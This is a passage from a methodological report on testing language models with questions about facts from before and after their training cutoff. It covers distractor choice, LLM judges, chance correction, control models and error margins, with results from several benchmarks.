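|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Popular wrong options lowered the two commercial models' scores by six to seven points but made almost no difference to the small models' scores. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide a tendency to choose famous options.

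They also report that 99.8% of errors on questions with popular wrong options went to an option more popular than the right answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every wrong option in those questions is more popular than the right answer. The accuracy figures are better evidence and suggest a moderate effect in strong models.

Even a moderate preference for famous names can distort a comparison of old and new facts. The right answer to a question about a popular fact is often a famous name, while the answer to one about recent news may be someone few people had heard of before the cutoff. If the tester ignores fame when choosing the wrong options, the preference raises the score on popular facts and lowers it on new ones, which exaggerates the gap between the two scores.

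### Multiple choice and free answers

A model that must write its own answer has no options to compare or rule out. *OKBench* also has a free-answer version, in which each answer is a phrase of at most ten tokens from the article. Without the article, GPT-4o got 17.7% of these questions right, compared with 60.0% when it could choose from four options. With the article, it got 91.8% right with free answers and 96.6% with options. The gap between a model that lacks the fact and one that has it is therefore much wider with free answers.

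Models can still guess correctly on free-response questions. Without internet access, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested got between 3.5% and 21.5% of the news questions right, although each question drew on several articles and one of the researchers had checked it by hand. With search, the best system got 90% right.

Open-ended and multiple-choice questions also test different abilities. Abdallah and colleagues asked five models questions without options, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly, adding three wrong options that were all more popular than the answer. The models chose correctly only about half the time. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to choose famous names, but they do not report results for the same questions with random options, so the switch to multiple choice may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

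Free answers work better when the answer is a short name, number or date. Their main drawback is that scoring requires a list of accepted wordings or a reliable judge. Multiple choice is easier to score and can show which wrong answer a model tends to select.

### "Unknown" and "outdated" options

When a fact has changed, a model's wrong answer may come from ignorance or from outdated knowledge. Wu and colleagues' answer options can distinguish the two, but one option is an unrelated answer that is often implausible. A better set would have five options: the current answer, the outdated answer, two plausible answers that were never true, and "Unknown".

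Suppose a model answers 200 such questions as follows:

| Option | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Current answer | 20% |
| Outdated answer | 44% |
| Two answers that were never true | 8% each |
| "Unknown" | 20% |

The model picks each of the two answers that were never true about 8% of the time, which indicates how often it picks an option by guessing. It picks the outdated answer 36 percentage points more often than that, which is a measure of outdated belief. It picks the current answer 12 points more often than the guessing rate, either because it has learned some of the new facts or because the questions contain clues. It picks "Unknown" 20% of the time, acknowledging that it doesn't know the answer.

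A model may choose an outdated answer because that answer is famous, rather than because the model's knowledge is out of date. In the question about Lionel Messi's team, the outdated answer, Paris Saint-Germain, is a more famous club than Inter Miami. At least one answer that was never true, such as Bayern Munich, should therefore be as famous as the outdated one.

How often a model answers "Unknown" depends heavily on its caution. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, the abstention rate on news questions without search ranged from 43% for Mistral Small to 77% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wording may also matter. In the version by Abdallah and colleagues where "none of the above" was correct, models chose it only 11% of the time on average. To find out what the model knows, the tester also needs a run without such an option.

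### From a news item to an accepted question

On 21 March 2025, Sudan's army retook the Republican Palace in Khartoum from the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. *OKBench* includes two questions from an article about this event, which are useful first drafts for a test of GPT-4o.

A tester's first draft of a question is "Who is the army chief leading Sudan's military advances as of March 21, 2025?" The answer is Abdel-Fattah Burhan, who already led the army when the war began in 2023. The tester rejects the question because the answer had not changed since GPT-4o's training cutoff.

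A model can sometimes guess a new fact from older knowledge. One example is the question "Which location did Sudan's military retake on March 21, 2025?", with the options Arab Market, Al-Maliha, the Republican Palace and Khartoum International Airport. The answer is the Republican Palace. A model that knows about the war could guess this because the palace is the seat of government and the army had been attacking it for a long time.

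The third draft is "On what date in 2025 did Sudan's army retake the Republican Palace in Khartoum?" This wording states that the army retook the palace, which a model could guess, and leaves only the date to be answered, which a model could not guess. The options are 7, 14, 21 and 28 March. They have the same form, and none is more famous than the others. The tester chooses the position of the right date at random, because always adding one earlier and two later dates would be a clue.

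The tester then runs the question with and without the source. The run with the source includes the article's publication date, since a news report may say only "Friday", and the model should answer 21 March. In the run without the source, five models whose training ended before March 2025 must each choose a date. If four or more choose 21 March, the tester rejects the question or looks for a remaining clue.

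If the question passes, the tester records that it tests a new fact with no outdated answer, and lists 21 March 2025 as the date the fact became public and the article as its source. A question about which force held the palace the next day would test a changed fact, but it has only two plausible answers, so a model could guess correctly half the time. The accepted question works for GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Astra could answer it from memory because its training data extends to April 2026.

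## Scoring the answers and measuring the gap

After accepting questions about facts from before and after the cutoff, the tester puts them to a model and compares the scores. The two raw percentages can differ because of how the tester ran the model, marked its replies or allowed for guessing, so the tester should decide how to do all three before looking at any results.

### Running the questions

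The tester switches off search and all other tools, then asks each question in a new conversation containing only the question, its options and the instructions for answering, as Li and colleagues did for FinCutBench. In a shared conversation, one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, the question about when Sudan's army retook the Republican Palace reveals who held the palace afterwards. The tester should ask the questions about old and new facts on the same day with the same settings, because a company can change a hosted model at any time.

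A model may answer the same question differently each time, so it helps to ask three times and average the results for each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model testing, recommends repeated answers to get steadier scores. It advises against doing this by changing the temperature, which sets how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. Repeated answers don't replace more questions, though. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, warns that counting repeats as independent observations makes the margin of error look too small.

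The tester should run the whole test twice, once requiring an answer to every question and once allowing the model to reply "I don't know".

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Suppose two models are allowed to abstain, and each answers 10% of the questions about emerging facts correctly. The first abstains on 80% and is wrong on 10%, while the second never abstains and is wrong on 90%. Their accuracy is the same, but the first is right on half of the questions it answers, compared with a tenth for the second. The tester should therefore report the shares of right, wrong and abstained replies separately.

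*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on current Australian clinical policy, reports declined questions and wrong answers separately. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and answered 24.8% wrong, so it got about 55% right. Ten models with higher accuracy gave wrong answers more often. A clinic that passes declined questions to a person might prefer Haiku to those ten. The researchers reached Haiku through a service that used a prompt they had no record of, and that prompt may explain some of Haiku's caution.

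### Marking free answers

Another language model, called a judge, usually scores free-form answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply. The reference should list every acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference mark down correct answers that the reference omits. It also cites earlier work in which judges without a reference accepted too many wrong answers.

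Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) compared two language models with a person as judges of 200 answers in *TiEBe*, a benchmark of questions about world events. The person accepted 58.5% of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 53.0% and disagreed with the person on 11.5%, while GPT-4o accepted 54.5% and disagreed on 9.0%. These figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 rejected 17 answers the person accepted and accepted six the person rejected. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 13 and five.

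The automated judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, was also stricter than people. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, rejected an answer they had accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they had rejected in 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were correct but not specific enough for the judge.

A judge's errors shrink the measured gap even if they are equally common for old and new facts. In the TiEBe check, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 14.5% of the right answers and accepted 7.2% of the wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is a, these error rates give a measured accuracy of 0.855a + 0.072(1 − a) = 0.072 + 0.783a, so a true gap of 45 points would appear as about 35.

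Scoring errors that are more common for new facts can widen the gap instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 judges mark each reply by the reference they were given. On questions from FreshQA, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was plausible. The judges often rejected replies that matched the reference.

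The cause seems to be a conflict between the reference and the judge's memory. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. It was larger when the replacement was a very famous person, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly.

The new answer looks like one of these replacements to a judge trained before the fact changed. It will usually be plausible, so GPT-4o's eight-point drop is a better guide to the likely damage than its 33-point drop. Instructions to reason step by step reduced the eight-point drop to about two points but made the 33-point drop slightly worse. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every question set, so a stronger judge helps more than a better prompt.

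Testers should check the judge by hand, separately for old and new facts. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice recent changes, is a good example to follow. For each type of question, the researchers drew 100 answers that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. One of them marked all the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Correcting for chance

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the chance level and k the share of answers that it knows. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, then:

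a = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (a − c)/(1 − c)

A score at chance level gives k = 0 and a perfect score gives k = 1. When questions have different numbers of options, c is the average chance of guessing right. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams with three or four options per question, uses the same formula. One of its subsets has a chance level of 30.4%. For free-form answers, c is close to zero, so k is nearly equal to a.

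The post-cutoff gap and the popularity gap then become differences between values of k instead of between raw accuracies.

### Adding a control model

The formula corrects for random guesses but not for informed ones. If the older questions happen to contain more clues, k will be higher for them even in a model that knows none of the facts. A control model can measure this difference. Its training ended before both periods, so whatever it scores above chance comes from clues and older knowledge. The net gap subtracts the control's gap from that of the target, the model under test:

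net gap = (target's k before − target's k after) − (control's k before − control's k after)

"Before" and "after" refer to the target's cutoff. The table gives an invented example with four options per question.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| Target's k | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Control's accuracy | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
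| Control's k | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Net gap** | | | **0.52** |

For example, k = (0.82 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.76 for the target's older facts. The control had no access to either set of facts but did slightly better on the older questions, so 0.08 of the target's gap of 0.60 is probably due to the older questions being easier.

Simple subtraction can correct too much, because the target may remember some of the facts that the control guessed. The tester can allow for this by using the control's accuracy in place of c. The target's k is then (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.70 before the cutoff and (0.37 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.05 after it, a gap of 0.65. This assumes that the target guesses exactly as well as the control when it doesn't know the answer. Reporting both this gap and the one from simple subtraction shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

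The control model, like a model that screens questions, should be strong enough to notice clues, but older models are usually weaker and miss some clues that the target model would use. The older Qwen models that served as controls for FinCutBench averaged close to 25% accuracy, which rules out easy clues but not subtle ones.

A model with a later cutoff can also act as a control. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a forecasting study, tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024, which falls after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.204 and DeepSeek's was 0.136, where lower is better. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, so DeepSeek did better only in the period its training covered.

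Comparing two models only once is less convincing, because they differ in much more than their cutoffs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how seven models rate the same texts, instead followed two of the models across their own cutoffs and used the other five as controls for changes over the year. DeepSeek's distance from the average rating of all seven rose by 0.028 after its cutoff, and 0.020 of that rise remained after the pattern common to all the models was removed.

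### Margins of error

If each accuracy comes from n questions, the standard error of the raw gap is:

√[a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n]

Here a₁ is the accuracy before the cutoff and a₂ is the accuracy after it. With 400 questions in each set, the standard error of the target's gap in the example is about 3.1 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points either side of the raw gap of 45 points. If the tester asked every question three times and counted 1,200 questions per set, the margin would wrongly shrink to 3.5 points.

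The net gap is less certain because it combines four scores. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap is 0.52, plus or minus 0.12. The real margin is probably smaller, since the target and the control answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why paired comparisons like this are more precise than comparisons between models tested on different questions. The tester can't pair the old questions with the new ones, and so needs plenty of each.

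Several questions about one event also give less information than as many questions about separate events, because a model that doesn't know about the event will probably get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* provides a formula that accounts for this. For example, if each article supplies five questions and results within an article have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of 6 points grows to about 8.

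A gap of 45 points is easy to detect. When accuracy is around 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result for a gap of ten points.

### Two OpenAI models with different cutoffs

TiEBe shows how much a later training cutoff can raise a model's overall score. Almeida and colleagues collected events from Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events for 22 countries and for the world, covering 2015 to April 2025. For each event, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a question from a source cited on the page. The resulting 23,446 questions include 17,370 in English and 6,076 translations into the languages of the countries concerned.

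GPT-4.1, with a cutoff in mid-2024, scored highest of the nine models tested. It was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. On events from before 2023, which both models' training covered, its lead was two points. About 41% of the questions concern events from 2023 onwards, so if every question counts equally, GPT-4.1 must have led by about 31 points on those.

The nine models' accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and then fell for 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more questions about those later years. Almeida and colleagues reported refusal rates separately because the judge marked refusals as wrong. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, scored poorly partly because it refused many questions, even about events before its cutoff.

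Scores also varied by country. For events before 2023, the models' average accuracy on a country's events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its gross domestic product (GDP), but only 0.15 with its population. Scores for nine countries were at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest difference was 40 points. This is probably because people publish more about rich countries, which would make it a form of popularity gap, but Almeida and colleagues did not examine any training text.

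If the old facts came mainly from American sources and the new ones from around the world, the post-cutoff gap would also reflect that difference in geography. Both sets should therefore contain the same proportion of questions from each country.

### Popular and unseen entities

In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared popular entities with ones too new for a model to have seen. They took 2,106 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, such as films, storms, products and companies, and removed phrases from Wikipedia sentences about them for the model to fill in, which is called a cloze task. In a sentence about RNA vaccines, for example, the model had to fill in what mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram (DNA inside the cell).

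The researchers measured the perplexity of the missing phrase (lower means more probable). They tested three models on about 35,000 such sentences and on another 8,000 about popular entities of any age. They then added the opening sentence of the entity's Wikipedia article as a definition and repeated the test.

| Model | Popular | From 2017–2019 | From 2020–2021 | Popular, with definition | From 2020–2021, with definition |
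|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 13.0 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| BART-large | 22.7 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 21.1 | 22.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 22.3 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the models process the sentences differently. For all three models, phrases about the entities from 2020–2021 were the least predictable. None of these entities appeared in the training data for T5 or BART. A few may have appeared in GPT-Neo's, which included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020.

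Adding a one-sentence definition removed most of the difference between popular and unseen entities, which fell from 6.1 to 0.9 for BART and disappeared for GPT-Neo. This suggests that the models did worse on unseen entities mainly because they lacked information about them, not because the sentences were harder. Definitions helped less with popular entities because the models already had some information about them.

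Adding the right definition lowered T5's perplexity on the newest group by 5.8, but adding the definition of a randomly chosen entity also lowered it by 2.1, so part of the improvement did not depend on having the right definition. In the other two models, a random definition made the results worse.

*Entity Cloze By Date* measures how well a model predicts text, so its scores can't be converted into the share of facts the model knows. The models it tests are also tiny by current standards. Still, researchers don't have to write any questions to test whether a model has learned about a new entity. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) used this method to study ways of adding knowledge to a model.

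### Crossing date with popularity

Onoe and colleagues compared new entities with popular ones but did not vary popularity among the new ones. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, did both. They compared versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from three dates: September 2021, January 2024 (which stood for the models' cutoff) and May 2024. The comparison sorted facts about people into three groups:

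- **Stable** facts were the same on all three dates.
- **Evolved** facts existed in September 2021 and had changed by May 2024.
- **Uncharted** facts first appeared after January 2024.

Evolved facts are roughly what this report calls changed facts, and uncharted facts are roughly what it calls new facts. Tang and colleagues kept a fact only if a linked Wikipedia article mentioned it. For stable facts, the article had to mention the fact on all three dates. For the others, the current answer could appear only in the later version. They used templates to turn the facts into questions, which GPT-4o-mini rewrote in more natural language. The set has 3,819 stable, 3,491 evolved and 2,954 uncharted questions, including "multi-hop" questions that chain two or three facts.

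Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, gave free-form answers, and software compared them with the accepted ones. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on questions about a single fact. The column for evolved facts counts only current answers as correct, and the next column also accepts outdated ones.

| Condition | Stable | Evolved | Evolved, outdated answers accepted | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
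| Closed-book | 31.6 | 7.0 | 24.6 | 10.8 |
| Sentence containing the answer | 86.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 59.4 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Search by meaning (Contriever) | 77.9 | 49.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Further training, closed-book | 38.6 | 10.3 | 31.2 | 17.3 |

In the closed-book test, the model scored 20.8 points lower on uncharted facts than on stable ones, and 24.6 points lower on evolved facts. Most of its successes on evolved facts disappeared when only current answers counted. Mistral-7B, the other small model in the test, had almost the same pattern, scoring 29.8% on stable facts, 5.8% on evolved facts and 10.0% on uncharted facts.

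When the model was given the source sentence, the gap between stable and uncharted facts shrank to 3.4 points. The uncharted questions were therefore about as easy to understand as the stable ones, and most of the closed-book gap came from missing knowledge. Evolved facts remained harder even with the source sentence, because the model sometimes gave an outdated answer instead.

Search recovered much of the loss for uncharted facts but less for evolved ones. The search programs supplied 15 short passages from a collection of about 15,000 articles. Adding 370,000 unrelated articles lowered the result for uncharted facts from 72.7% to 64.9% with Contriever, one of the search programs. The researchers also tried further training, first on 552,000 questions and answers generated from the articles and then on the articles themselves. This raised accuracy by only 6.4 points on uncharted facts and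 by 7.0 points on stable facts.

Multi-hop questions separated the groups less clearly, with closed-book accuracy of 22.2% for stable facts, 14.0% for evolved facts and 17.9% for uncharted facts. On evolved and uncharted facts, the model did better on multi-hop questions than on simple ones, probably because the last link is often easy to guess. One example in the researchers' instructions for writing questions is which entity preceded Ksenija Zadorina's country of citizenship. A model can guess the Soviet Union from the Russian name.

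Tang and colleagues also grouped the questions by page views, the measure of popularity used in PopQA. Closed-book accuracy rose with popularity for stable facts but barely changed for evolved and uncharted ones. If the model had failed on uncharted facts because their subjects were obscure, it should have done better on the famous ones. The subjects of uncharted and evolved questions were also more popular on average, with about 24,000 and 43,000 page views respectively, compared with 16,000 for stable questions.

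This design separates two gaps. The popularity gap is the rise in accuracy on stable facts as their subjects become more popular. The post-cutoff gap is the difference in accuracy between stable and uncharted facts about equally popular subjects. The post-cutoff gap is widest for famous subjects, because accuracy on stable facts rises with popularity while accuracy on uncharted facts stays low. It is narrow for very obscure subjects, because the model knows little of either kind of fact. A tester should therefore report the post-cutoff gap for each popularity band as well as the overall average.

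### Old facts with new dates

A fact can enter Wikidata long after it became true. Onoe and colleagues warned, for example, that an editor might add an ancient queen in 2022. They instead dated each entity by its origin, and left out people because someone may become famous decades after their birth. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the database, so an old fact that an editor added in 2024 could count as uncharted. They acknowledge this problem and report that questions about these late additions are hard for models to answer.

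Requiring a new mention in Wikipedia removes only some of the old facts mislabeled as new, because editors may add them to articles late. Popularity doesn't help identify the rest, because a famous actor's little-known award from 1998 would look like a new fact about a popular person.

These errors mix the two gaps again. Suppose that 30% of the uncharted facts are really old but rare, and that Llama gets 15% of those right and 9% of the truly new ones. Its overall score on uncharted facts would then be 10.8%, which matches the actual results. About 5 points of the 20.8-point gap between stable and uncharted facts would come from rarity and about 16 from date. The gap between stable and truly new facts would be 22.6 points.

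Another problem is that the evolved group can include changes from as early as September 2021, more than two years before the assumed cutoff. One example in the instructions for the people who checked the questions is the occupation of Ashley Neal, a former footballer. The current answers are "driving instructor" and "YouTuber", but the article cites a count of his subscribers from December 2023, so his new career was public before the January 2024 cutoff.

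Scores for larger models raise similar doubts. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 25.5% of the uncharted questions right in a closed-book test, although these facts were supposed to be newer than its training data. A score that high on free-form answers suggests that some of the facts were old or easy to guess. The same table gives DeepSeek-V3 closed-book scores identical to two decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so it is unclear which model the scores belong to.

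To avoid these problems, a tester can keep EvoWiki's design but date each fact by its earliest public report. Testing a control model whose training data ends before the period begins would then reveal many of the old facts still mislabeled as new, because the model could answer questions about them.

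## What a gap shows and what it does not

Suppose a tester has dated the facts, matched the questions for popularity, corrected for guessing and found a post-cutoff gap of 45 points. The natural conclusion is that the model did worse on the later questions because its training text lacked the answers, but this depends on four premises. If one of them fails, the gap can be too wide, too narrow or missing. The evidence that a model with a wide gap handles new problems badly is much weaker.

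### Four premises

To blame the gap on missing knowledge, the tester has to assume that:

1. The later questions are as hard as the earlier ones, apart from their date.
2. The training text contained the earlier answers and lacked the later ones.
3. A model that lacks the later answers cannot infer them.
4. The model tried to answer the later questions as often as the earlier ones.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the gap | How to check |
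|---|---|---|
| The later questions are harder | Too wide | Supply the source; ask an older control model |
| The later questions are easier | Too narrow, or reversed | The same two checks |
| The training text contained some later answers | Too narrow | Leave a safety margin after the cutoff |
| The training text lacked some earlier answers | Too narrow | Take earlier facts from before accuracy starts to fall |
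| The model can infer some later answers | Too narrow | Ask an older control model |
| The model abstains more on later questions | Too wide | Require an answer |

A measured gap can be close to the true gap only because two errors nearly cancel. Suppose a model giving free answers remembers 60% of the earlier facts and none of the later ones, so the true gap is 60 points. If it can infer 30% of the answers it doesn't remember, it scores 72% on the earlier questions and 30% on the later ones, a gap of 42 points. If it also declines half of the later questions, its later score drops to 15% and the gap widens to 57 points.

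Only harder questions and extra abstentions make the gap too wide, and both are fairly easy to check. Giving the model the source article, as in *OKBench*, shows whether it can understand the later questions, and requiring an answer removes the abstentions. If the gap is still wide after both checks, that is strong evidence of missing knowledge. If there is no gap, little can be concluded, because any of the other four failures could have hidden one.

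*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, evaluated 15 models on questions whose sources were older or newer than each model's training cutoff. Fourteen did at least as well on the newer questions, and the researchers concluded that contamination was unlikely to have raised the scores. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% on the older questions and 76.5% on the newer ones, and GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% and 72.6%. A lack of training data cannot improve a model's answers, so the newer questions were probably easier, or there were too few to give reliable scores (GPT-5.4 had only three). In either case, contamination could still have raised scores on the older questions.

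### Theorems from before and after the cutoff

Researchers often read a drop after the cutoff as a sign of contamination, reasoning that the model must have seen the earlier questions or something close to them. *Test of Time* examined whether this drop depends on how the questions are written.

The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that have one definite answer and take more than five steps of reasoning. For example, one question is about a sequence of numbers that only rises or only falls within fixed limits. The model has to find how far along the sequence one must look to be sure of finding a stretch where the numbers barely change. Software filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, then human checkers rejected 47 more and kept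 1,643, spread roughly evenly over the 26 months. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered them without search.

Average accuracy across the eight models and two subjects rose by 2.19 points after the cutoffs, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models did better on the later physics questions, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Two did worse on the later mathematics questions: Llama 3.3 70B fell from 24.4% to 19.2%, and o3-mini from 49.1% to 45.6%.

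The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results as independent. The eight models answered the same questions, so easier questions in later months would have raised all their scores together. The researchers call the rise puzzling and suggest that the growing number of papers includes more trivial ones. If so, the first premise failed, and easier questions could have hidden a small drop.

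### The same papers with words missing

The researchers then made cloze questions from the same papers by removing five meaningful terms from each abstract for the model to fill in. For example, the missing word in "the [blank] Schur process" is "symplectic". Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 500.

This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff. On 400 of the papers, the drop was 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, RealMath, it was 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o mini and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B.

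These drops are small, and the three on the 400 papers could be chance. Each abstract had five blanks, for a total of 2,000, and if half came from after the cutoff, the margin of error on each drop would be more than four points. The RealMath drops are more convincing because all three models also did worse under two other ways of scoring the same answers.

In two further experiments, o4-mini reworded question sets on which models had done worse after their cutoffs. The first used 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems. o4-mini changed the names, setting and test values but kept the solution method, so a problem about numbers that add up to a target became one about weights. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done visibly worse on problems released after their cutoffs, but that pattern was no longer clear after the rewording.

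The second experiment used multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. The rewording changed the questions but not the answer options. The table shows accuracy on events after the cutoff minus accuracy on events before it, in percentage points.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded by o4-mini | Change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | +2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | +2.03 |
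| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | +3.85 |

The rewording moved all three results in the same direction, by two to four points, but GPT-4o mini kept about two thirds of its drop. The researchers give only the differences, without margins of error or the accuracy before and after, so it is unclear whether the rewording made the earlier questions harder or the later ones easier. The models may have recognised the original wording of the earlier questions, or o4-mini, whose cutoff is June 2024, may have known about some of the later events and added a clue.

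### Tracing answers to their source

Influence functions are a more direct way to look for recall. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The researchers applied them to OLMo 2, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They chose 40 papers from that text and wrote a cloze question and a theorem question about each. For each question, they ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence on the model's answer.

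For the cloze questions, the source paper was the most influential document in 77.5% of cases and among the top three in every case. For the theorem questions, it came first in 17.5% of cases and in the top three in 25%. All 40 papers were in the training text, so a model may have been trained on a paper without drawing on it noticeably to answer a question about it. The researchers therefore warn that the lack of a drop after the cutoff does not prove that there was no contamination.

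The difference between 31 and seven papers out of 40 is too large to be chance, but the experiment covers only one fairly small model and 40 papers, the most the researchers' hardware could process in a day. A cloze question also repeats most of the abstract, so shared wording partly explains a strong link to the source. A document's influence on an answer does not show whether the answer was right.

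### Why news questions behave differently

These results are consistent with the steep drops on news and financial facts, such as GPT-6 Astra's on FinCutBench or the small Llama model's on *EvoWiki*, because a model needs different things to answer the two kinds of question.

Answering a theorem question requires no new fact. A mathematician who has never seen the paper can derive the bound from the definitions in the question, and a model can try the same. The third premise therefore fails, even though the paper may be newer than the cutoff. By contrast, a model cannot work out by reasoning the minute in which Ferran Torres scored in the World Cup final.

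The cloze questions fall in between. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction of text that a model has already seen, which usually works only if the wording changes little. Having seen an abstract helps a model fill in the blanks from memory, but a model can also guess many of the missing words from the rest of the passage. The models filled in roughly 30% to 50% of the blanks correctly for abstracts from both before and after the cutoff, so most of their correct answers probably came from such guesses.

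Rewording a question breaks its match with the training text, but the model still needs the same fact to answer it. Rewording should therefore remove a gap caused by memorised wording and leave most of a gap caused by missing facts. The partial change on the Wikipedia questions fits this, though the drops there were modest to begin with. Rewording by hand should make little difference to a question that nobody could answer without the news.

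### Coverage that builds up over time

The second premise can fail gradually. Newspapers report an event first, and then follow-up stories, encyclopaedia entries, court cases and anniversaries add to the coverage for months or years. If a model is trained a few weeks after an event, its training data includes only the first reports. Models recall a fact better when more documents mention it, so they should recall recent events less well than older ones, even when both happened before the cutoff.

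In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models' performance declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly at the training cutoff. They tested 30 models on forecasting questions with known outcomes, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on 7 June 2024, and grouped the questions by how long before a model's release each one closed. Twenty-one models were significantly more accurate on questions that closed 60 to 80 months before release than on questions from the last 20 months. When the last 20 months were compared with the period 20 to 40 months before release, 13 models were more accurate on the older questions and two on the newer ones.

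Part of the decline occurred because a model's knowledge cutoff comes before its release date, often by many months, so some questions in the last group concerned events missing from its training data. The later questions may also have been harder to forecast. The results are consistent with growing coverage as an explanation, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it by counting how many documents covered each event.

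Because of this fade, the size of a gap depends on the age of the earlier facts. Facts from five years before the cutoff tend to give a larger gap than facts from one year before, although the model's accuracy on later events is the same in both comparisons. A tester should therefore report the dates of the earlier facts along with the gap.

### Texts and questions that change

New text can also contain old information. Zhu and colleagues measured how well models predict text from different months by the average number of bits needed to encode each character, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. The models predicted BBC news less well over time, but their prediction of new Wikipedia articles stayed about the same. GPT-4o classified 92% of a sample of the BBC texts as recent and 98% of a sample of the Wikipedia texts as historical. A new article about the history of India may contain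 no emerging facts, so questions about it would produce no gap.

The way people write can also change over time. Models were much better at predicting arXiv papers from around March 2024 onward. Zhu and colleagues suggest that authors had begun to write more like language models as ChatGPT became widely used. If so, later abstracts would be easier for models to complete, whether or not the models had been trained on them. *Test of Time* takes its cloze questions from abstracts of the same period, so the drops it reports may understate how much training on a paper helped.

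The outcomes of later events can also be easier or harder to forecast than those of earlier ones, which a control model with an older cutoff can reveal. To make sure that a right answer came from memory, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, had two people remove predictable events from a list of major events. The questions then asked for exact dates, such as the day the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground off Italy.

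Liu and colleagues also show that a tester can't simulate a new fact by telling the model to ignore an old one. They asked models for these dates as if it were a week, a month or a year before the event, and counted only dates that the model could recall when asked directly. The correct response was to decline. When explicitly told to imagine that it was one week before the event and not to use later information, GPT-4o still gave the true date in 38% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 98%. A fair test of how a model does without certain facts therefore requires facts that are missing from its training text.

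### A wide gap can belong to a better model

Zhu and colleagues report that stronger models lose accuracy faster after release. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 66% on forecasting questions from before its release and 36% to 47% in the two-month periods that followed. This was the largest fall among the GPT models they discuss. They suggest that developers may have raised its initial accuracy in ways that reduced its later performance.

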